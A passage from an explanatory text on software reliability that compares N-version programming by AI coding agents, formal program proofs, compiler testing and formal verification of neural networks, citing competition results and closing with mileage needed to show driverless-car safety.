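Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much to write as one. AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs, have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screen, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs.

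| | Knight and Leveson | NASA experiment | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 | 48 |
| Inputs | 1,000,000 | 921,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average failure rate, one program | 0.0007 | 0.006 | 0.00039 |
| Average failure rate, three programs voting | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | 0.00013 |
| Improvement from voting | 17 times | 30 times | 3 times |
| Coincident failures: observed / expected | 1,255 / 127 | not reported | 429 / 115 |

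Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which is the main reason Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the average makes voting look better than it was, because one bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it.

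Most of the other failures came from one mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a given circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. In 121 of the 1,128 pairs of programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and voting cannot correct an error that two of the three programs in a group share. As a result, voting made failure only modestly less likely. Of the three-program groups, 32 percent failed at least once, compared with 44 percent of single programs, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

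The paper traces most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits some of the rarer faults, but the circle mistake looks more like a geometry error, because the condition is clear. Knight and Leveson likewise thought that none of their common faults came from the specification.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks by having twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, that share was below 30 percent. Mixing models helped more than mixing languages or prompts. Contest problems are much smaller than real control systems,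 but the result suggests that the shared errors in the anti-missile programs were not unique to that task.

### How a program proof works

A proof avoids the question of independence because it covers every input that meets its assumptions. For example, to find a name in a sorted list, a program can look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. If the remaining entries run from position lo to hi, the obvious formula for the middle is (lo + hi)/2, rounded down.

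The formula is mathematically correct, but programs often store positions as 32-bit signed integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If lo and hi are both 1.5 billion, their sum of 3 billion is too large. On a typical computer the sum wraps around to −1,294,967,296, and the program looks for the middle of the list at position −647,483,648. Tests on lists with fewer than a billion entries will never trigger this error.

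To prove the calculation correct, the developer writes down what can be assumed about its inputs and what it must achieve. Here the assumption is that 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ 2,147,483,647. The result must lie between lo and hi, and every intermediate value must fit in 32 bits. A tool turns these statements into proof obligations, which are mathematical claims that must hold if the program is correct. One obligation is that lo + hi never exceeds 2,147,483,647. This is false, so the proof fails, and the tool may report a counterexample in which lo and hi are both 1.5 billion.

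Rewriting the formula as lo + (hi − lo)/2 solves the problem, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Because 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the difference hi − lo lies between 0 and hi, so it fits.
2. Half of that difference, rounded down, lies between 0 and hi − lo.
3. Adding lo gives a result between lo and hi, which also fits.

These steps cover about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of positions. Testing could also have found the fault, since about half of all random pairs from the full range overflow. People miss it in practice because they test with short lists. A developer who attempts the proof must handle the large values or explicitly rule them out.

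The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If lo is −1.5 billion and hi is 1.5 billion, hi − lo is 3 billion and the new formula also overflows. The developer must also prove that no part of the program supplies a negative position, just as Ariane's engineers had to check that the velocity stayed within the assumed limits. Proving that the search finds the name also needs a stronger requirement. A formula that always returned lo would satisfy the current one, but a search using that formula could get stuck on the same entry forever.

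### Three kinds of tool and their limits

Static analysers can prove some properties automatically by calculating the range of values that each variable may take. Such a tool would correctly warn that lo + hi might overflow. But if it tracks each variable separately, it cannot use the fact that lo never exceeds hi, so it also raises a false alarm about lo + (hi − lo)/2. A more sophisticated analyser would track this relationship but require more computation.

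A model checker explores every state that a program or design can reach. This makes it well suited to finding race conditions like those in the Therac-25. Two tasks of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion different orders, far too many to test individually, but many orders lead to the same state, which the model checker can examine just once. However, adding a single 32-bit variable can multiply the number of states by four billion. This growth, called state explosion, often forces engineers to check a simplified model of the design instead of the program itself.

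With an interactive theorem prover, a person supplies the main ideas of the proof and the software checks every step. For example, if a program has a loop, the person may need to find a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Theorem provers can handle lists of any length and programs with an unlimited number of states, but they require a lot of skilled work.

No tool can settle every question about every program. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program eventually stops. Someone could write a program that runs the tool on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tool predicts, so the tool would be wrong about that program. Alan Turing published such an argument in 1936, and it extends to almost any question about a program's behaviour. A tool must therefore sometimes raise false alarms, miss faults, fail to finish or need a person's help. Developers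 can still prove properties of particular programs, especially if they write them in a simple style with proof in mind. Real computers also have finite memory, so in theory a tool could check every state, but state explosion usually makes this impractical.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

Compilers allow an unusually direct comparison between verified and ordinary software because many of them do the same job. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run, and a mistake in that translation can make a correct program behave wrongly. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved much of it correct.

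In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which. This method uses redundancy to find faults during testing rather than to hide them in operation, so it can be useful even if the compilers don't fail independently. However, it will miss an error that all the compilers share.

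Most of the work in Csmith went into making the random programs unambiguous. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effect is undefined and 52 for which it allows several behaviours. If a program contained one of these, two correct compilers could turn it into code that gives different results.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several that companies routinely used for safety-critical systems, crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another. One version of the popular compiler GCC mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reported bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release.

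CompCert also had bugs, some of which silently produced wrong code, but these were in parts that the proof did not cover. Yang and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), report that as of early 2011, a later version still under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors. They had spent about six years of processor time trying. The bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler were absent from CompCert.

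This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, that proof can supply part of what testing cannot. The testers were not CompCert's developers, they used the same tool on every compiler, and they found none of these errors where the proof applied. However, Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, among other features, so the result does not extend to those. The comparison is also limited because the compilers differed in more than whether they had a proof.

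Yang and colleagues doubted that the same approach would work for the ordinary compilers. Many of those compilers' bugs were in optimisations, the steps that make a program faster. Nobody had written precise specifications for these steps, so a verification tool would have had nothing to check them against.

Compiler bugs also matter for other verified software. Yang and colleagues mention Airbus's verification of fly-by-wire software and seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof about its source code. (A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do.) If the compiler mistranslates verified source code, the aircraft or computer may behave incorrectly despite the proof. Developers have to verify the translation separately or trust the compiler.

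### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for bugs. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network and have to agree on their data even if messages arrive late or a machine fails. The rules they follow, called protocols, are hard to test because so many sequences of events are possible.

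Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, many of them serious and some able to crash servers. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a discussion of the paper on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Faria (2017) pointed out that the paper places these bugs in the specifications, in the tools used alongside the proofs, and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and network. The researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the protocols and found none.

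MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains how such bugs arise. The verified part may rely on a wrong assumption about the operating system, or the specification may be too weak. For example, the specification might not require the system to carry out each request at most once. A program could then satisfy it and still deduct money twice when a customer's withdrawal request is delayed and sent again.

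Both studies support Rushby's view that the main weaknesses of a proof are wrong formal statements and gaps between what has been proved and what runs. They also suggest that once developers have proved a protocol correct, they can spend more of their testing time on the specification and the connecting code.

Fonseca and colleagues also contrasted the clean protocols with ordinary distributed systems, which had known protocol bugs. Jones (2017) replied to Faria that this comparison is unfair to other methods, because proof takes a lot of effort, and developers who spent the same effort on testing or review might have removed those bugs too. He wanted to know which technique gives the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. Neither the compiler study nor the distributed-systems study can show this, because neither compared teams with equal budgets.

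### What proof costs

The National Research Council committee claims that formal methods may be cheaper when the demands on a system are highest. A plausible reason is that testing takes longer as the permitted failure rate falls, while a proof takes the same effort whatever the target. At Andy German's rate of five lines per person per day, verifying 5,000 lines would take about four person-years. Testing would probably be cheaper for a target of 10⁻³ failures per hour, which takes four months to test, but not for 10⁻⁷, which takes 3,400 years on one machine.

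However, the proof covers only the specified properties, while the test supports a claim about the failure rate of the whole program.

Figures from large projects show that conventional methods are expensive, but they do not show that formal proof would have been cheaper. In May 2005, US auditors were tracking 16 major projects to modernise air-traffic control. Eleven were over budget, by more than $5.6 billion in total, and nine were between two and twelve years late. The auditors cited software as the main reason. Such projects also suffer from changing requirements and poor management, and proving properties of the finished code would not fix those problems.

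The market for security products is consistent with the other half of the committee's claim, that formal methods cost more when the demands are low. The top three of the seven Common Criteria levels require formal specifications. With a handful of exceptions, commercial products are evaluated only at the lowest four levels, and vendors of widely used software have not committed to formal methods. This suggests that most vendors do not find formal methods worthwhile for ordinary products, but it is not enough to determine how demanding a system must be before they are worth their cost.

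Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment, by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in 1988, that had compared N-version programming with other ways of spending the money. The experiment used eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Butler and Finelli argue that better experiments could settle the choice between redundancy and proof only for systems with low or moderate reliability targets. For ultrahigh reliability, testers would never see enough failures under either method to compare them, so engineers have to extrapolate or rely on other arguments.

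AI could reduce the work of writing proofs, as it has reduced the work of writing several versions of a program. A person does not have to trust the language model that writes a proof, because a proof checker will reject any step that does not follow. But the checker cannot verify that the specification describes what people want. An AI system that confuses the circle through three points with the smallest circle containing them could make the same error in a formal specification, and a program proved to meet that specification would still be wrong.

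One defence is to write two specifications separately and compare them. Knight and Leveson report that C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had earlier done this in a formal language and checked mathematically that the two were consistent. The comparison exposes an error only if just one of the specifications contains it. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, about one in nine pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. If specifications written by AI share errors as often as those programs did, someone who understands the application will still have to check them.

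## Proving properties of neural networks

Formal verification needs a specification, and for many learned components nobody can write one. Engineers can state exactly when a railway signal may show "go", but they cannot state in terms of pixel values which images contain a pedestrian, which is why developers use machine learning to detect pedestrians. Labelled photographs let developers measure how often a network is right, but a proof needs a specification that covers every image the camera might produce.

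Requirements are also hard to connect to what is inside a network. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check those lines. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains why this fails for learned components. In a conventional controller, a reviewer can expect the value of a constant to be explained by the physics of the aircraft. A network may have millions of parameters, and the only explanation for the value of any of them is that training produced it, so the reviewer would have to trace it back to the training data.

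Developers of conventional software also measure how much of the code their tests run, since a test cannot reveal a fault in code it doesn't run. This measure is nearly useless for a typical image classifier, which performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. Testing it on a single photograph can run almost all the code, but the network may still fail to recognize a pedestrian in another photograph.

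### What training leaves open

The National Academies list five properties of machine learning that cause trouble in safety-critical systems. One is that learning is statistical. Training reduces a network's errors on the training data but seldom eliminates them, and good results on that data do not guarantee good results on new images. Mathematicians have derived limits on the error for new data, but these limits depend on assumptions that rarely hold in practice.

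Nobody can trust a neural network on inputs its training data did not cover, and it is hard to say what the data covered. Camera images contain so many pixels that any two images are far apart numerically, even if they show the same street. Many developers also reuse data collected for another purpose. Networks are also bad at detecting when an input is unlike anything in their training data, so a car may not slow down when it meets something new.

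The committee's other two concerns are that people cannot inspect a large network for errors and that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. In the committee's illustration, a change too small for a person to see made AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, label a school bus as an ostrich.

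Such small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose that a network's score for "bus" were a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in an image, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Colour values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Changing every value by one step in a random direction would typically move the score by about 0.015, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change lower the score, for a total drop of 5.9. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can calculate how the output responds to each pixel and use the same method. Testers who add random noise to images are therefore unlikely to find these errors.

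Durand and colleagues consider resistance to small changes important, even though few people may want to attack the camera of a landing aircraft, because such changes also occur in normal operation.

### Five percent of images and one failure in a billion

The National Academies' comparison of ImageNet accuracy with the reliability of critical systems also mixes units. In one version, the committee compares a 5 percent error rate, which it calls excellent, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹, and concludes that statistical learning alone cannot achieve the lower rates. The 5 percent is a share of images. The report gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, though such targets are usually per hour.

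Most misreadings cause no accident, so comparing a 5 percent error rate with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour means little until engineers know how often a misreading leads to harm, which depends on the rest of the system. If a car's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a network with a 5 percent error rate misreads 1,800 of them. If each misreading caused an accident, the network could misread no more than one image in 36 trillion and still meet the target, a much wider gap than the one between 5 percent and 10⁻⁹.

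Durand and colleagues show how much the reliability target can vary within one system. In their illustrative analysis of an aircraft that lands itself, the probability of a wrong pitch angle must be below 10⁻⁹ per approach, but the camera's network is allowed to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. The network's target can be looser because conventional systems limit and monitor its output. A network that missed the runway on 5 percent of approaches would be 500 times too unreliable. But the network's target is the same as Sizewell B's original one, so about 46,000 failure-free approaches would demonstrate it, if they represented real ones.

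### Bounding a small network

Developers can prove narrow statements about a network even though nobody can formally specify what a pedestrian is. The most common is local robustness, which means the network gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given input. For an image, the distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value.

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results and applies a function to the total. The most popular function is relu(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two such units:

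y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Trying a few million inputs would support this but not prove it.

The simplest method calculates the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The method allows both units to output 1 at once, which is impossible because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both equal 1.

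Splitting the problem into two cases solves it:

1. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs 0. Then y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
2. If x₁ is less than x₂, the first unit outputs 0. Then y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

The maximum is therefore 1, which the network reaches when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the property is true.

A better approximation can avoid the split. When z lies between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both units with their lines gives

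y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the lines preserve how the two units depend on them. Replacing a unit with simpler limits like these is called relaxation, which is usually fast but loses information. When x₁ equals x₂, the network's output is 0, but the relaxed bound is still 1. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove anything useful.

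A method that uses only relaxation is sound, because it never certifies a false property, but it is incomplete. If it fails to prove a property, the property may be false or the bounds may be too loose. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, describes a choice between incomplete methods, which handle larger networks but raise false alarms, and complete methods, which give definite answers but scale poorly.

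### Why the cases multiply

A unit is undecided if its total could be either positive or negative for the permitted inputs. Each undecided unit has two cases, so n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten units can have 1,024, and 300 can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations may be impossible, as in the small network, where the two units are never both positive, but a verifier has to determine which ones.

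Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a network of ReLU units can violate a property is NP-complete, so the difficulty is not just a weakness of existing tools. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method always finds a counterexample, or rules one out, in a reasonable time. Such a method would also solve many other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

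The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each variable in the puzzle is either true (1) or false (0), and the solver has to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". That clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and the unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. The sum of one such unit per clause is 0 only if every clause is true. The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, so the network adds up x − relu(2x − 1) for every input x, which is 0 at both of those values and positive in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether both sums can be 0 would therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

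This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest whose problems include 100 of these puzzles. The largest have 100 variables and thus about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Four tools solved all 100 within the time limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle.

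### Branch and bound

The best tools get such results by combining relaxation with case-splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Search for a counterexample, for instance with the methods attackers use. If one turns up, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by fixing the sign of one undecided unit or by halving the range of one input.
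4. Repeat the procedure on each half.

The bounds usually get tighter after each split, because fewer units are undecided. When they are tight enough to prove the property for one half, the tool can discard all the combinations in that half without examining them. Discarding a branch after fixing 10 of 300 units rules out 2²⁹⁰ combinations at once. In the worst case, the tool can discard almost nothing, and the running time grows exponentially. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that combined methods like this have proved properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLU units.

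### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the case analysis by changing the classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common answer. A small change to the original image changes the collection of noisy copies only a little, so the most common answer cannot change suddenly.

The guarantee has a simple formula when the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a noisy copy has at least probability p of receiving the most common answer, with p above one half, no change to the image smaller than

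R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter that answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

This method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size or design. But the system has to estimate p by sampling. By the same reasoning as in failure-free testing, about 690 noisy copies that all get the same answer are enough to show that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence. For each image, the guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and the network must run hundreds of times to produce it, which may be too slow for a moving car. The protected distance is also small. If an attacker spreads a change of size 0.58 evenly over 150,528 colour values, each value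 moves by less than half a step.

### Collision avoidance, then and now

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that gives aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, scores five possible instructions, and selects the one with the lowest score.

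These networks are much better suited to proof than an image classifier because their inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write a requirement that covers a range of situations. For example, they could require that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. In 2017, checking a single property of one network took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

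The competition still uses the ten original properties, which make 186 problems when applied to the various networks. In 2026, three of the thirteen tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, often in a few seconds. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, especially graphics processors, but better methods of calculating bounds have clearly helped too.

Verifiers found counterexamples for 47 of the 186 problems, about a quarter. In each case, the network violates the requirement, and a better verifier cannot change that. Developers would have to retrain the network or show that the requirement was stricter than necessary for safety.

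### What the 2026 competition measured

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main sets of problems. A year later, the competition had thirteen tools and 24 main sets. α,β-CROWN, which combines fast relaxation on a graphics processor with branch and bound, won both times.

In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. "Solved" does not mean that the network passed. The tool proved 1,982 of the properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, leaving 209 unsettled. The results varied a lot between sets:

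| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
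| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed to settle more than a third of the problems for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than relu units. The size of the permitted change to the input matters too. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel vary, so most of the network's units were probably already decided.

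The VGGNet-16 and transformer results show that verifiers are no longer limited to toy networks, though researchers often describe them that way. Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers work only for small networks with relu units and do not scale to realistic aircraft applications, a claim that is now too strong. Still, 18 properties of one network are not many, and Dolcetti and colleagues point out that language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16.

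The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to use such networks in a car. The set has 45 properties, covering three networks, three randomly chosen test images for each network, and five sizes of allowed change to each image. No tool proved any of the properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. One of the networks had classified 96 percent of German signs correctly in ordinary tests. To save memory and energy, these networks use only two values, +1 and −1, for most of their parameters, so the results may not apply to other designs.

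The percentages also depend on how people chose the problems. For the transformers, the designers removed images that a simple method could verify and images on which an attack succeeded. For CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, they removed the easy images but kept some with known counterexamples. So the share of problems that a tool solves does not measure the share of real images on which a network is robust. It also cannot show progress from year to year, because the problems change. Ladner and colleagues propose a fixed set for that purpose.

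### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have faults. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged wrong, either because it was false or because the tool claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and even α,β-CROWN gave one.

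The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but the score for a set of problems cannot fall below zero. NeuralSAT had 86 of its wrong answers in one set, lost all its points there and still came fourth overall. This ranking may suit a research contest, but a regulator would probably be much less forgiving of a tool that certified even one false property.

The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance, so they give a claimed proof full marks unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties, although no other tool proved more than 123 and ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. The transformer proofs may be correct, but a faulty tool that claimed a proof every time would have got the same score, because the designers had already removed the images with known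 counterexamples.

Two sets of problems address this weakness. One is the 3-SAT puzzles, whose designers know the answers because they constructed the puzzles. The other contains networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the second set.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the tool that came second overall, in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers found no wrong answers. But this only shows that no other tool's results contradicted Vibecheck's, which is weaker evidence than a proof that its code is correct. It would be better for verifiers to output proofs that a small, separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues hope to require eventually.

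### Rounding errors

A correct verifier may still prove something about a slightly different network than the one that runs. Many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the results of most calculations. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and different processors or software libraries may add them in different orders. An output very close to the limit set by a property can therefore satisfy the property on one computer and violate it on another.

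The organisers have had to deal with this problem in their scoring. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. In 2026 they required each counterexample to obey the input limits exactly, then ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full marks, but the organisers did not treat this as refuting another tool's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on implementation details. Developers of safety-critical systems could use a verifier that accounts for rounding, as the French tool PyRAT does on ordinary processors. They could also prove a stricter limit than they need, with a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

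### The price of provability

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. During training, they calculate bounds on the output for a small region around each image and penalise the network if the bounds allow a wrong answer. This typically makes the network less accurate.

Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with such a method. The networks classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries. One network classified 83.5 percent of the images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66 percent that it would stay correct under every change of up to two colour steps. With eight steps, the corresponding figures for a comparable network were 57.2 percent and 35.5 percent.

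Some of the gap arises because the verifier runs out of time. For the two-step network, it failed to settle 6.6 percent of the images within 1,000 seconds each, so the true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6 percent. A wider version had a certified accuracy of only 60.3 percent, but the verifier left 14.3 percent of the images unsettled, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6 percent. The wider network may therefore be more robust even though its certified accuracy is lower. A developer who chose between them by certified accuracy might pick the less robust network because it is easier to analyse.

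A similar conflict has appeared in geotechnical engineering. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines models that predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground weakened by an earthquake. The models are collections of decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions and are easy to translate into logic. The safety specifications require the models' predictions to be physically consistent, for example in how they respond to the depth of the water table.

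WisPaper's *Can machine learning systems be formally certified for safety-critical applications?*, an AI-generated summary of research, describes a study that tested 33 model variants trained on data from 7,291 sites. One unconstrained model was 80.1 percent accurate but violated all four specifications. A fully constrained model satisfied three and was 67.2 percent accurate. No variant both exceeded 80 percent accuracy and satisfied all four specifications. The summary also reports that when a model broke a specification, a popular tool for explaining predictions sometimes ranked the responsible input as the least important.

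If these figures are right, they show a conflict for these models and this data, but do not prove that every model must face one. The threshold was demanding, since the unconstrained model exceeded it by only 0.1 percentage points. The constraints may also reduce accuracy less in practice than the figures suggest. If the records contain errors, or if wet sites differed from dry ones in some unrecorded way, a physically absurd model could score better on this data than a sensible one. Engineers would then have good reason to prefer the sensible model despite its lower accuracy, especially for ground unlike the sites in the data.

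### What a robustness proof does not cover

A more basic limitation is that real-world changes usually do more than alter each pixel slightly. Durand and colleagues note that pixel noise can represent sensor errors but not changes in brightness or scale. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can turn a black point at the edge of an object white, a change of 255 steps. A person would hardly notice the shift, but a proof that covers changes of up to two steps per pixel would not apply to the shifted image.

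Some of the competition's problems are meant to be more realistic. In one set of 100, a robot's camera moves or turns slightly, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of them. But the designers' examples are movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees, and a working robot's camera will move much further than that.

Another approach uses a second neural network to generate realistic variations of an image, then verifies both networks together. α,β-CROWN and several other tools solved all 72 problems of this type, in which the generator slants handwritten digits. This method covers larger and more natural changes, but only those the generator can produce. For example, the proof does not cover fog if the generator never learned to produce it. Someone also has to judge whether the generated images resemble real ones.

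Robustness also concerns only whether the answer changes, not whether it is right. A network that labelled every image "pedestrian" would be perfectly robust. In practice, verifiers start from test images that people have labelled, so a proof can show that the network correctly classifies slightly changed versions of those images, provided that the changes do not alter the true label. New images on the road have no labels, so a proof about one of them could show that the network's answer is stable, but not that it is correct.

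Safety depends on generalization, which is how well a network performs on data it has never seen. In a talk featured in MathWorks' *Top 10 Countdown*, Arthur Clavière of Collins Aerospace presents a formal approach to verifying generalization for avionics. Any such proof needs an assumption about how the true answers behave between the labelled examples. For an aircraft component that wears out gradually, engineers may be able to justify limits on how fast its remaining life can change. An equivalent assumption is much harder to justify for photographs of pedestrians, because two very similar images can differ in whether a person is standing in the shadows.

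Most proofs also cover a single calculation, while a controller acts repeatedly and each action affects its next input. Fink and colleagues explain that proofs about such loops require a model of the equipment as well as the network. Some tools calculate every state the system could reach after a fixed number of steps. Others look for a mathematical function that behaves like energy. If it falls at every step, the system must settle. In the 2026 competition, two tools solved all 80 problems of this type for a simplified drone controller. The result depends on how closely the drone matches the model, a small neural network that the designers trained to imitate the drone's movements.

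Network proofs are most convincing for this kind of component, a small controller with a few physical inputs and requirements that engineers can write down, and least convincing for perception, the main reason for using machine learning in cars. In *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that methods still struggled with large, complex models and that few researchers had validated their methods in the real world.

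## Machine-learning systems in service

Driverless taxis depend on learned perception that nobody can yet prove correct, so the best evidence about their safety comes from their record on public roads. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes detailed crash data. The data cover the whole system, in which learned components work alongside maps, ordinary software and remote staff. They can show that the system is safe enough to use, but not how often its learned components make mistakes.

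### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. This distance comes from the same failure-free formula that gives 342,000 years for flight software.

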